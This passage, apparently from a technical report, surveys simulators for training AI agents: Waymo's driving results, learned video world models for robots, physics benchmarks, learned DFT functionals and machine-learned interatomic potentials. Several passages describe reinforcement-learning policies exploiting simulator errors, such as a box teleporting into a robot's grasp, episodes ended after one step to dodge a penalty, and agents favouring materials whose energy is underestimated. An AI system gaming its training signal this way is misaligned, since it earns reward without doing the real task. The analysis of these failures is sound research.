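Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These are the company's own figures, though Quartz (2026) notes that the research behind an earlier release passed peer review. The cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped. The human benchmark covers surface streets, so the comparison gives little information about freeway safety. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably, because at the US rate of a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about three over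 the same distance.

Self-driving cars still have trouble with unusual situations. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and had begun to resume it by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Developers need the right mix of signs, barriers, workers and other drivers in their tests. Finer vehicle physics is unlikely to fix the problem, because the physics of a closed lane is simple.

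Waymo has combined simulation with a great deal of real driving to produce a useful and apparently safe service. We can't tell how much simulation contributed, because Waymo hasn't published a comparison with software trained without it.

### Which tasks reach which grade

The table applies the three grades of adequacy to these results. Each grade describes the best current evidence for a task, so individual simulators may do worse.

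| Task | Grade | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on ordinary ground | Good enough for deployment | Slippery or soft ground |
| Racing a drone on a known course | Good enough for deployment | New courses and conditions |
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | Good enough for some simple tasks | Unfamiliar objects and long tasks |
| Turning objects in the hand | Useful early practice, sometimes good enough for deployment | Lasting contacts, hidden objects, motor errors |
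| Assembling parts | Good enough for selected parts | Very tight clearances |
| Handling cloth | Good enough for a few specific tasks | A different material model for each fabric |
| Driving in traffic | Useful early practice, combined with extensive real driving | Human behaviour and rare situations |

The pushing experiment falls between two grades. With simulated data, near-perfect performance took about 50 real demonstrations, compared with somewhere between 50 and 150 without it. That reduction is worthwhile, but a simulator good enough for deployment should reduce the number much more. None of the tasks has a simulator that can replace experiments for safety decisions, although some simulators may be accurate enough to reject poor policies.

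These tasks differ mainly in how much the policy depends on things the developers can measure beforehand. A walking robot has the same legs and motors everywhere, so one set of measurements remains useful on many floors. A household robot handles a different object at almost every step, and its simulator needs the shape, weight and friction of each, or at least a realistic range. A car encounters people whose intentions nobody can measure and whose behaviour also depends on what the car does. Feedback also helps with some tasks more than others. A walking robot can recover from a slightly misplaced foot, but a household robot may not be able to pick up a glass it has dropped.

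## Simulators learned from video and sensor data

Engineers can't write and tune equations for every garment a household robot handles, and nobody has good equations for how an impatient driver behaves. Developers can extend a learned simulator by collecting more recordings instead of working out more physics. But the simulator may predict badly in situations where recordings are scarce.

### From recordings to a simulator

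Most learned simulators for robots and cars work on video. An encoder compresses each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, z. A predictor takes the recent values of z and the latest action a, and generates the next value,

$$\hat z_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(z_{t+1}\mid z_{t-k},\dots,z_t,a_t),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and k sets how far back its memory goes. A decoder turns the result into an image, and the policy chooses its next action from that image. The predictor then adds its own output to the history and continues as if a camera had recorded it.

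NVIDIA's technical report *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulator of this kind, built from its Cosmos 3 video model. The encoder packs four video frames into each value of z. The predictor starts from random noise and removes it in a few passes, guided by the earlier frames and the robot's actions. It generates video in short chunks. The policy has to supply all the actions for a chunk before generation of that chunk starts, so the policy can't react to anything that happens within the chunk.

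Some learned simulators use no images. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* examines one for a four-legged robot. It uses the last 32 states and commands to predict 45 numbers, including the body's speed and each joint's angle, speed and torque.

Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, which video doesn't include, so the simulator has to determine whether the robot succeeded. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), the simulator was right about 87% of the time, and the policy received the wrong reward in the remaining cases.

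Most video also lacks any record of actions. NVIDIA's DreamDojo, described in The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, uses "latent actions" instead. A network infers from the video what changed from one moment to the next, and that change is treated as the action. Developers then train the model on recordings from a particular robot so that it learns which motor commands produce which changes.

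### How prediction errors grow

Suppose each prediction adds an error ε and the network multiplies any error already in its input by a factor L. After h steps the total error is

$$e_h=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^{h}-1}{L-1}.$$

If L is 0.95, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 20ε. If L is 1.05, the total reaches about 2,600ε after 100 steps, which is two seconds of robot control at 50 steps per second. A small change in the network can therefore determine whether it is usable for those two seconds.

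In practice ε also grows, because a neural network that receives a slightly distorted image may not have been trained on similar images. Its next prediction is then worse, and the one after that starts from an even more distorted image. A physics engine, by contrast, applies the same laws of motion even when the position it receives is slightly wrong.

Developers reduce this problem by having the network predict several steps in a row from its own output and training it on the error across the whole sequence, instead of giving it the true state before every step. In the audit of the legged-robot simulator, networks trained one step at a time were more accurate one step ahead, but after two seconds their error was 2.6 times that of networks trained on their own output, so a developer who checked only the next step would have chosen the worse method. At 7.4 seconds, the networks trained on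 their own output did better on all ten recordings held back for testing.

Video simulators still run for only minutes at a time, which is long enough to simulate picking up a cup but not tidying a kitchen. Google DeepMind said of Genie 3 in 2025 that inaccuracies tend to accumulate and that the model's visual memory went back about a minute. Its successor, Genie 4, announced in October 2026, has similar limits, though published figures vary. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* reports "a few minutes" of continuous interaction, while The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports consistent scenes for up to two minutes. When subscribers got access in November, the limit was about one minute, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), and the older Genie 3 offered up to three.

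### Rare actions and failures

Training minimises the average error over the recordings, so rare events have little influence on what the network learns. If a glass falls in one recording out of 10,000, getting every fall wrong barely raises the network's average error. Failures are especially rare in robot demonstrations because the people who record them try to succeed, and developers often discard the failed attempts.

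The audit measured the effect. Given the true history up to that moment, the simulators that the auditor trained on fall-free recordings predicted a real fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The original developers' published model missed all eight falls it was tested on. ("Real" here means in a physics engine, which stood in for the robot.)

Skewed recordings can also teach a network the wrong cause. If a hand in a lifting pose is nearly always holding something, the network may learn that the pose makes the object rise. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a policy that exploited such an error when training a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. Inside the learned simulator, moving the hand into a lifting pose made the box teleport into its grasp. In another case, the hand pulled the box in from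 a distance with an "invisible force". The researchers ran the policy on the real robot and retrained the simulator on recordings of what happened, which removed both exploits.

This repair uses real trials efficiently because running the policy exposes the errors that matter. But the policy may exploit another error after the next round of training, and each round takes more time on the robot. Developers must also run a policy they know is wrong, which is acceptable for a robot handling a box but not for a car in traffic.

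Another defence is to train several predictors and reduce the reward where they disagree. In the audit, disagreement was a good guide to which predictions were worst, but not to how large their errors were. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within the predicted margin, whereas a well-calibrated margin would contain 68%. In one simulator, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode after a single step.

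*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the real ranking is the reverse. Intuitively, among very many policies, some have nearly equal real scores, so even a tiny error can swap them, though such a swap lowers real performance only slightly. The paper also shows that a less strict kind of exploitation can be avoided over short enough tasks, which is another reason to keep simulated episodes short.

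### Why a more accurate model can train a worse policy

More data doesn't automatically solve the problem. The auditor generated six million steps of motion, some with heavy noise or random movements, and trained new simulators on them. One predicted the physics engine's behaviour more accurately than the published model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when the auditor used this simulator to run a policy known to walk well, the simulated robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none in the published model. He traced part of this failure to his mistakes in scaling the data and to too little training, so the result doesn't prove that more data can't help.

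A second experiment avoided those mistakes by making small adjustments to the published model. All 18 adjusted copies predicted the next step more accurately than the original, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. The best predictor of success came from running the known good policy inside each simulator. The auditor ranked the simulators by how well that policy followed its walking commands, and this ranking roughly matched the quality of the policies they produced, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Ranking them by how much each simulator's several predictors disagreed during the test was slightly more accurate, at 0.84. However, developers working on a new robot may not have a good policy to test with, and all the simulators came from one original model, on one robot with one gait.

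### Results on real robots

Despite these problems, practice in learned simulators has improved policies for real robot arms. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a policy trained by imitation succeeded in 43.4% of real attempts, averaged over four tasks. After reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model, it succeeded in 75.1%. π0.5, the best of the other policies tested, succeeded in 61.4%. The improved policy also finished faster when it succeeded, apparently because it made fewer corrections.

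*WorldSample* (2026) trains policies on a real robot and adds generated experience to each real attempt. Over five tasks, its policies succeeded 82% of the time, while HIL-SERL, an established method of training on the real robot with human help, reached 56% with the same number of demonstrations. On the hardest task, the figures were 42% and 10%. Because this compares two different methods, some of the difference may come from something other than the generated data.

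*World-VLA-Loop* alternates between improving the policy and improving the simulator. Training the policy in the simulator raised its real-world success rate by 23.4 percentage points in one setting and 13.3 in another. After the developers refined the simulator and trained the policy again, the success rate rose by another 13.3 points on average. *World-Gymnast* (2026) compared a learned simulator with SIMPLER, which uses a conventional engine, and found the policy trained in SIMPLER less suitable for real robots.

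These gains are substantial, but each method's developers chose the tasks, which were few and short. The robots also started with policies trained on demonstrations. The experiments therefore support using a learned simulator to get more from real data, but they don't test whether one could train a robot from scratch.

### What the large systems can do

In published work, Google DeepMind has trained its SIMA agents mostly outside Genie. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that learned from recordings of people playing video games and then from reinforcement learning in games and research environments. In the environments where it trained, the agent succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA. In 2025 Google DeepMind gave a SIMA agent goals inside Genie 3 worlds to test whether the two were compatible. The company's page on Genie 4 still lists learning new skills in Genie worlds as a future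 application.

The robotics demonstration for Genie 4 is also far from motor control. A language model breaks a task into steps and passes them to Genie as text, and Genie generates video of a robot carrying them out. A policy that controls joints must learn what happens when a finger closes two millimetres too far, and a text instruction doesn't specify movement that precisely. Google DeepMind says that objects can change or drift, and that interactions between several agents remain hard to model.

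NVIDIA's simulators respond to robot movements, and NVIDIA has published their speeds. The table shows the computing time for 30 frames, or one second of ordinary video, calculated from figures in *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026), a Korean summary of NVIDIA's report.

| Simulator | Hardware | Frames per second | GPU time for 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms, from actions | 1 GB300 | 48.1 | 0.6 seconds |
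| Video guided by another simulator | 1 GB200 | 15.85 | 1.9 seconds |
| Driving, seven cameras and a laser sensor | 16 GB200s | 16.7 | 29 seconds |

At an assumed price of $6 per GPU-hour, a simulated second costs about a tenth of a cent for the robot arms and five cents for the car. That is far less than a real robot and its operator cost, but a physics engine is much cheaper still. Choi and colleagues' humanoid practised the equivalent of 85 days in an engine, and generating that much video at the speed of the robot-arm model would take one GPU 53 days. Speed also reduces quality. The fast driving model scores below NVIDIA's slower version on image quality and laser data, and below the previous generation on some measures. NVIDIA says separate validation is needed to establish whether its simulators are useful for training or testing policies.

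Waymo built its neural simulator on Genie 3 and claims that the wide range of video used to train Genie lets the simulator create events Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo acknowledges that longer scenes are harder to keep stable and take more computing, and it has made a more efficient version of the simulator for them. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios its cars* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. An engineer can see that a simulated elephant looks right, but needs other evidence that it moves as a real one would when a car approaches.

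### Rebuilding real scenes

Developers can also build a simulator from recordings of one real place. A common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until images rendered from them match the recorded ones, and can then render the scene from nearby viewpoints. According to Waymo, the images break down when a simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded the view from there.

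A generative model fills in what the sensors didn't record with something plausible. If a van hid part of the pavement from a car's cameras, the model may show that part empty or put a child there. Either is fine for training, where variety helps, but not for deciding whether the car would have avoided a particular accident, because the answer may depend on something the model made up.

A picture of a scene also doesn't specify how things move when a robot touches them. World Labs therefore combines generated environments with robot simulation and chooses a modelling technique based on what matters for each task. It says that its policies ran on real robots for an hour without human intervention in each of five tasks, but gives no success rates. If a robot made 120 attempts in its hour and none failed, its true failure rate would probably be below about 2.5%, but only if the hour was typical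 and not the best of several.

### Tests of physical law

Several benchmarks test whether video models obey physics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) sets 40 tasks in areas such as mechanics, optics and fluids, and measures positions and angles in the generated videos. For example, when a ball is dropped from rest, the distances it covers in the first three equal time intervals should be in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5. A video in which the ball falls at constant speed can look smooth and still fail. The eight models tested produced videos that looked smooth but got the physics wrong. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) uses human judges instead and scores each model separately on 13 physical laws, since an overall score can hide a failure on one of them.

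*PVBench* (2026) tested six models, including Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3. They scored markedly lower on physics than on visual quality and following the prompt, and were particularly weak on collisions, forces and changes in energy. SANA-Video 2.0 scored 58.2 for perception and smoothness over time but 39.0 for common sense about behaviour and causes. Seedance 2.5 did best overall.

Making a video model larger may not be enough to make its physics accurate. *PhysVid* (2026) reports that two versions of Wan, an open video model, both scored 0.24 out of 1 for physical common sense on the VideoPhy benchmark, although one has 1.3 billion parameters and the other 14 billion. The PhysVid model, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained with descriptions of the physics in each part of a video, scored 0.32. Newer models may do better. NVIDIA says Cosmos 3 leads on Physics-IQ, another physics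 benchmark, but ranking first doesn't show how accurate a model is.

In most of these tests, the model generates a video of a described event, whereas a training simulator has to predict the result of a particular action. A model could draw falling water badly and still be useful for simulating block stacking. For robots, a more serious problem is a simulator that looks convincing but ranks policies in the wrong order. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that this can happen because a small error in geometry or force can decide whether a grasp succeeds.

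### Can recordings replace hand-written physics?

Supporters of learned simulators can reasonably argue that video shows effects missing from physics engines, which contain only what someone programmed. DreamDojo learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video of people, with no hand-written laws of motion. Footage of cooking shows dough sticking to fingers even if nobody has a good equation for it. Broad video should also contain more failures than robot demonstrations do, because people drop and spill things in everyday life.

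This answer is right about structural error, but video doesn't directly record force or weight. A hand holding a mug looks much the same whether it squeezes with 5 newtons or 15, though the stronger grip would crush a paper cup. A closed carton looks the same full or empty until someone lifts it. Models can infer some of this information from motion, and force sensors can record more of it, but the sensor recordings have to come from robots or instrumented gloves. This brings back the data shortage that learned simulators were supposed to relieve. *WorldSample* found that its video model predicted poorly for the target robot until the researchers trained it on data from that robot.

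Equations also generalize further from measured cases than simulators learned from examples do. An engineer who has measured friction for a one-kilogram box can calculate the push needed to move a ten-kilogram one, but a network trained only on light boxes may predict that the heavy one slides just as easily.

Simulators learned from data therefore avoid hand-written approximations, but they are limited by what the recordings cover, including which actions people tried and which quantities the sensors measured. Broad video greatly extends that coverage for appearance and ordinary motion. It helps much less with contact forces and the unusual actions a policy tries during training, which are the areas where robots most need help.

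Some developers use a conventional simulator for the physics and a learned model for the images. One of NVIDIA's models takes the positions of objects from a conventional simulator and generates only the camera images. The policy trains on realistic images of objects that don't suddenly change position, but the simulator's errors in friction and contact remain.

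## Molecular simulators: accuracy, cost and reachable timescales

Chemists know the equation that governs electrons in ordinary molecules and materials, so they can calculate training data instead of recording it. Robot developers can't do this for cloth, where they lack both good equations and enough recordings. But the chemists' calculations take a lot of computing. An agent that designs drugs or battery materials needs accurate energies, which determine what reacts with what, and often needs predictions of what the atoms will do over seconds or hours. Learned methods have greatly reduced the computing needed for accurate energies, but simulating such long times is still very hard.

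### Why nobody can solve the exact equation

For a molecule whose nuclei are held still, Schrödinger's equation is

$$\Big[-\tfrac12\sum_i\nabla_i^2-\sum_{i,A}\frac{Z_A}{r_{iA}}+\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{r_{ij}}\Big]\psi=E\psi ,$$

in units that hide the physical constants. The wavefunction ψ describes all the electrons together, and E is their energy. The first term in the brackets is the electrons' energy of motion. The second is their attraction to the nuclei, where Z is a nucleus's charge and r a distance. The third is the repulsion between every pair of electrons.

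The third term, the repulsion between electrons, makes the equation hard to solve because the likely position of each electron depends on where all the others are. Each added electron therefore multiplies the number of values by 1,000. Even the six electrons of one carbon atom require 10¹⁸ values, which would take up eight billion gigabytes of storage. Without repulsion, a program could solve the equation for one electron at a time, and the table-salt calculation described earlier would need only 28,000 values instead of 10⁸⁴.

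Chemists have much better representations than a grid, and these raise the limit. But the computation needed for an exact solution still grows exponentially with the number of electrons (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*). A newer approach, which represents the wavefunction with a neural network, scales better. However, Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026), in *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, report that it requires so much computation to begin with that it is routinely used only for systems with a few heavy atoms.

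### Approximations and their cost

Chemists usually want energies to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), a standard they call chemical accuracy. Small errors matter because reaction rates fall exponentially with the height of the energy barrier the atoms have to cross. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five, and an error of 5 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of more than 4,000.

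Classical force fields need the least computing because they ignore the electrons. Density functional theory (DFT) keeps the computation manageable by using the electron density, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. The theory's only approximation is in the exchange–correlation functional, the term for how electrons avoid one another. The simplest functional, LDA, treats each point as if it lay in a uniform gas of electrons. PBE, long the standard for solids, also uses how steeply the density changes, and r²SCAN adds the electrons' kinetic energy. Hybrid functionals include a term calculated from the individual electron orbitals, which takes more computing.

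Two further methods, GW and coupled cluster theory, go beyond DFT. GW calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron while the others rearrange around it, so it is well suited to band gaps. Coupled cluster theory first treats each electron as responding only to the average position of the others, then adds corrections for two or three electrons moving together.

In the table, N is the size of the system. The reaction-barrier errors come from Luise and colleagues' comparison of several functionals on a set of 76 barriers.

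| Method | Cost grows as | A system ten times larger takes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical force field | N | 10 times as long | Depends on how closely the molecule resembles those used for fitting |
| DFT without hybrid terms | N³ | 1,000 times as long | 4–8 kcal/mol for barriers; band gaps often far too small |
| Hybrid DFT | N⁴ or more | At least 10,000 times as long | 1–5 kcal/mol for barriers |
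| GW | N⁴ | 10,000 times as long | Up to about 10% of the band gap |
| Coupled cluster | N⁷ | 10 million times as long | Under 1 kcal/mol for small molecules with ordinary bonds |

Band gap calculations show how these powers affect computing time. A simple oxide has about 100 outer electrons in its repeating unit. Suppose LDA takes one minute for it on a 128-core computer, and GW has the same constant factors but scales as N⁴.

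| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | About 2 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 years | About 19,000 years |

The largest figure depends on the program and the version of GW, because real programs have different constant factors and some versions use further approximations to make computing time grow more slowly. None of the computing times in the table guarantees 1% accuracy for an arbitrary new material. When van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev tested a full version of GW in 2006, it missed the band gap of calcium oxide by 7%, diamond by 8% and zinc oxide by 11%.

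That was still a fair description of the choices in 2023. Since then, functionals learned from data have weakened the link between accuracy and the amount of computation required.

### Skala, a learned functional

Skala, which Microsoft Research introduced in 2025, is a small neural network with about 385,000 parameters. It replaces the hand-written formula for the exchange–correlation energy and leaves the rest of DFT unchanged. It uses the same easily computed inputs as r²SCAN, but also passes information between each point in space and a central point at the nearby atom, so the energy in one place can depend on the density in another. When Luise and colleagues removed this step, the average error roughly doubled.

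Version 1.1, released in 2026, was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, up from 150,000 for the first version. Most came from wavefunction calculations about as accurate as the best coupled cluster methods. A functional affects its own input, because the program uses it to find the density and then applies it to that density. The network was therefore trained in two stages, first on densities from an older functional and then on densities it had produced itself. Some learned robot simulators were trained on their own predictions for a similar reason.

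The main test is GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of chemical problems. Skala's weighted error is 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best hybrid in the comparison and 7.3 for r²SCAN. The researchers removed from the training data molecules that matched those in the test, apart from single atoms and pairs, which makes the result more convincing. But the weighting gives more influence to problems with small energies, so 2.8 isn't the error to expect in a typical reaction. For the energy needed to break 183 small molecules into atoms, Skala's average error is 0.92 kcal/mol, which is within chemical accuracy. On the 76 reaction barriers its error is 1.75, while one hybrid's is 1.22. For the relative energies of different cages of 60 carbon atoms, Skala's error is 8.2, compared with 2.4 for B3LYP, a hybrid from the 1990s.

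Skala's computing time grows as N³, like that of ordinary DFT. Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* reports, from the developer's own measurements, that on a graphics card Skala takes as long as r²SCAN, and that on ordinary processors its overhead disappears for molecules with more than 20 to 30 atoms. Skala therefore improves the accuracy of the low-compute column in the band-gap table but doesn't shorten its computing times, so a calculation with 10,000 electrons still takes a very long time.

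Skala has not learned to model dispersion, the weak attraction between molecules that aren't bonded, and relies on a separate, fixed formula for it. It also lacks training data for molecules in which several arrangements of the electrons are about equally important. Its main tests cover only main-group elements, which leaves out the transition metals in many industrial catalysts.

Solids are a partial exception. Skala's training data contained none, but Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, applied the unchanged functional to crystals. For 13 forms of ice, its values for the energy holding the crystal together differed from those of a highly accurate quantum method by an average of 1.16 kilojoules per mole (0.28 kcal/mol), which is excellent for a functional trained without crystals. This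 accuracy required a very flexible description of the electron orbitals; with a smaller one, the error was 18 times larger. Skala also ranks some forms of ice in the wrong order because their energies are so close.

Skala predicted the shapes of harder crystals less accurately, making all ten of the solids tested too compact. The spacing in lithium chloride was 3% too short, which makes the volume 9% too small. This error matters in the search for battery materials, because the gaps between atoms affect how easily lithium ions move through a material.

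Skala's average band gap error over 15 materials was 0.43 electronvolts (eV), against 1.18 for PBE and 0.44 for HSE, a hybrid that needs more computing and is often used for semiconductors. An error of 0.43 eV is 8% of diamond's gap but about 60% of germanium's. The researchers used measured crystal structures, so the average excludes the effect of Skala's own errors in the spacing between atoms. When they replaced the inner electrons of every atom with a standard simplification, the average error rose to 0.78 eV. Skala can therefore match a hybrid's accuracy for many band gaps with much less computing, but 1% accuracy for an arbitrary material is no closer than it was in 2023.

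### Potentials that imitate DFT

Molecular dynamics needs the forces on all the atoms again at every step. At one minute per DFT calculation and one femtosecond per step, simulating a single nanosecond would take about two years. A machine-learning interatomic potential avoids this by learning to predict the results of DFT directly from the positions of the atoms. It usually adds up a contribution from each atom,

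$$E=\sum_i \varepsilon_\theta(\text{neighbours of atom } i),\qquad F_i=-\nabla_i E ,$$

where ε is a neural network with weights θ, and the neighbours are the atoms within a fixed distance, often less than a nanometre. Developers adjust θ until the energies and forces match a large set of DFT results. Because each atom depends only on its surroundings, ten times as many atoms take only about ten times as long. A step can take a few milliseconds, which is more than 10,000 times faster than the one-minute calculation.

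Behler and colleagues describe specialised and general-purpose potentials. A specialised potential covers a single material or type of reaction and can come very close to DFT accuracy after training on a few thousand structures. General-purpose potentials learn from up to hundreds of millions of calculations across most of the periodic table, and researchers can use them on a new material without training them further. These have made it routine to simulate glasses, defects in metals and the movement of ions through solid battery electrolytes. Researchers also use a potential for most of a search and DFT only for the final refinement, which can cut the computation needed to find stable structures and reaction barriers by up to 90%.

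Machine-learned potentials are still slower than classical force fields, which matters for proteins surrounded by water. They also leave out direct interactions between atoms beyond a cutoff distance, although electric forces reach much further. Developers have several ways of adding long-range forces but haven't agreed on when these forces are needed.

### Why a closer fit may not help

A potential's error has two parts:

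$$E_{\text{potential}}-E_{\text{measured}}=(E_{\text{potential}}-E_{\text{DFT}})+(E_{\text{DFT}}-E_{\text{measured}}).$$

Training reduces only the potential's error in reproducing its reference method, not the reference method's own error. Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues argue in *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) that for many crystals the second error is already larger. PBE, which supplied the training data for most general-purpose potentials, gets the energy of forming a crystal wrong by 50 to 200 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. The best potentials reproduce PBE to within tens of meV. If the fit is off by 20 meV and PBE by 100 meV, and the two errors are unrelated, the typical total is 102 meV. Halving the fit error reduces that only to 100.5 meV. If the two errors have opposite signs, they partly cancel, so a closer fit makes the prediction worse.

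Shinagawa and colleagues therefore changed the reference. They trained one network on 60 million structures calculated with PBE, three million calculated with r²SCAN, and other data. They labelled each structure so that the network could approximate either functional on request, then compared the results with measurements.

| Property | Average error when imitating PBE | Average error when imitating r²SCAN |
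|---|---|---|
| Energy of forming a crystal (1,100 crystals) | 162 meV per atom | 80 meV per atom |
| Surface energy (8 metals) | 0.45 J/m² | 0.27 J/m² |
| Melting point (13 materials) | 279 K | 133 K |

For the crystals, r²SCAN calculations without any neural network also had an error of 80 meV per atom. The remaining error therefore comes almost entirely from the functional, so fitting this potential more closely to its reference would improve accuracy very little.

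The melting point results are more mixed. Gold melted at about 830 K in the simulations, compared with 1,338 K in reality. An earlier potential fitted to PBE gave 972 K, so the functional seems to account for most of the shortfall and a poor fit for the rest. Platinum melted at almost 500 K too low a temperature with both functionals. The researchers attribute this to the fit alone, because direct calculations with a functional of PBE's type had given the right answer. Developers need either measurements or a better calculation to find out which source of error is larger for each material.

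LDA, the crudest functional, came closer to the measured surface energies than r²SCAN did, because two of its errors happen to cancel. A developer who chose a reference functional by this test alone would choose LDA and get less accurate results for molecules and crystals. The company behind the potential sells access to it and so has an interest in good results, but the paper compares predictions with measurements, which is the right kind of test, and reports the failures for gold and platinum.

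The accuracy of a machine-learned potential is limited by its reference calculations, a limit that Behler and colleagues call the quantum ceiling. Training on coupled cluster results can raise this limit, and researchers have already simulated liquid water at close to coupled cluster accuracy. More accurate functionals such as Skala could supply larger sets of better training data. A potential can also exceed the limit if it is corrected against experiment.

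### Pressure, clusters and surfaces

General-purpose potentials also fail in conditions that their training data left out. *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure* (Loew, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested them on crystals at pressures up to 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. The table shows their average error relative to PBE in meV per atom, so it measures only how closely they reproduce PBE.

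| Potential | No pressure | 150 gigapascals |
|---|---|---|
| M3GNet (an early model) | 33.8 | 346.8 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | 6.9 | 163.5 |
| MatterSim-v1 | 11.1 | 76.6 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | 4.1 | 41.7 |
| MatterSim, retrained on squeezed crystals | 73.5 | 31.1 |
| eSEN, retrained on squeezed crystals | 24.6 | 32.4 |

The best model's error grew tenfold. Loew and colleagues trace the problem to missing data rather than network design, and retraining on compressed crystals reduced the errors at high pressure. But it made both models much worse at normal pressure, because it partly overwrote their earlier training. Mixing some of the old data into the retraining should reduce this effect. Researchers now use potentials trained for high pressure from the start to study how minerals melt and deform inside planets, so developers can repair the failure once they know about it.

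A similar weakness appears when a material has edges. Benedini, Loew and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Machine Learning Potential for Systems with Reduced Dimensionality*, compared 11 potentials on 10,000 bulk crystals and equal numbers of thin layers, wires, and molecules or small clusters. Nearly all of the models did very well on bulk crystals and progressively worse as the structures lost dimensions. Most of their training data came from bulk crystals, in which an atom has neighbours on every side. eqV2, which predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, failed to find a stable shape for three of the bulk crystals and 620 of the molecules and clusters. Such models are two to three times faster, but their forces don't conserve energy exactly, and small errors can keep the atoms from settling. Another direct-force model, ORB-2, failed on only one of the molecules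 and clusters, so predicting forces directly doesn't always cause this problem.

The best models had average errors below 10 meV per atom for every kind of structure. Benedini and colleagues consider this good enough to replace DFT, but that depends on what is being calculated. Chemical accuracy is about 43 meV for a whole reaction, not for each atom. In a cluster of 20 atoms, errors of 10 meV per atom add up to 200 meV, or 4.6 kcal/mol, unless they cancel between the start and the end of the reaction. They often partly cancel, but less reliably in the steps that make up much of catalysis, where a molecule leaves a surface and its surroundings change completely.

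The direction of these errors affects which candidates a trained agent would choose. At high pressure, the potentials tended to underestimate energy, which makes materials look more stable than they are. An agent rewarded for finding stable high-pressure materials would favor the compounds whose energy the potential underestimates most, which is a form of simulator exploitation. For clusters and molecules, most models overestimated energy. An agent choosing between candidates of different kinds would therefore pass over good clusters, and nobody would discover the mistake because the rejected clusters would never be made.

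### Half a trillion steps

Even with a perfect potential, long processes would be slow to simulate. Many changes in proteins take a millisecond or longer, and simulating one millisecond in steps of two femtoseconds takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps. If each step took a thousandth of a second to compute, the simulation would run for 16 years. At one minute per step, it would run for 950,000 years. The atoms can be divided among extra processors, but the steps must be computed one after another.

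D. E. Shaw Research built Anton, a computer designed only for molecular simulation, to reach longer timescales. Its chips calculate the forces between atoms directly in hardware and exchange results with very little delay. In 2010 the group reported the first protein simulation to cover a millisecond of simulated time. The third generation, from 2021, runs over half a million steps per second for a small protein in water. That is more than 100 microseconds of simulated time a day, so a millisecond takes about a week. Anton reaches this speed with classical force fields, so errors in those force fields also affect its long simulations. Very few laboratories have access to an Anton machine.

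Most of those steps are spent waiting. A molecule jiggles in one shape for a long time and then quickly crosses a barrier into another. The average wait is roughly

$$\tau\approx\frac{h}{k_BT}\,e^{\Delta G/RT},$$

where ΔG is the height of the barrier, T the temperature, R the gas constant, and h/k_BT about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ seconds at room temperature. A barrier of 10 kcal/mol takes about 3.5 microseconds to cross, and one of 20 kcal/mol takes more than a minute.

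Enhanced sampling shortens the wait by changing the energies on purpose. In metadynamics, a common method, the researcher first picks a quantity s that describes the change, such as the distance between a drug and its target. The program then adds a small amount of energy to every value of s the simulation has already visited. The valley gradually fills up until the molecule spills over into the next one. If the added energy lowers a barrier from 20 to 5 kcal/mol, the wait drops from over a minute to less than a nanosecond. The program afterwards corrects for the energy it added,

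$$p(s)\propto p_{\text{biased}}(s)\,e^{V(s)/RT},$$

where V is the added energy and p the probability of finding the molecule at s. If the altered simulation spends equal time in two shapes, and the program had raised the energy of the first by 2 kcal/mol, the real molecule spends about 29 times as long in the first.

Researchers have combined this method with machine-learning potentials to study the breakdown of urea in water and reactions on the catalysts used to make ammonia. The method works well when someone knows what to choose for s. If the drug can leave only after a side chain of the protein swings out of the way, and s records only the distance, the side chain may take as long to move as it would without the method. The corrected result gives the share of time the molecule spends in each shape, but it does not directly show how fast the molecule moves between them.

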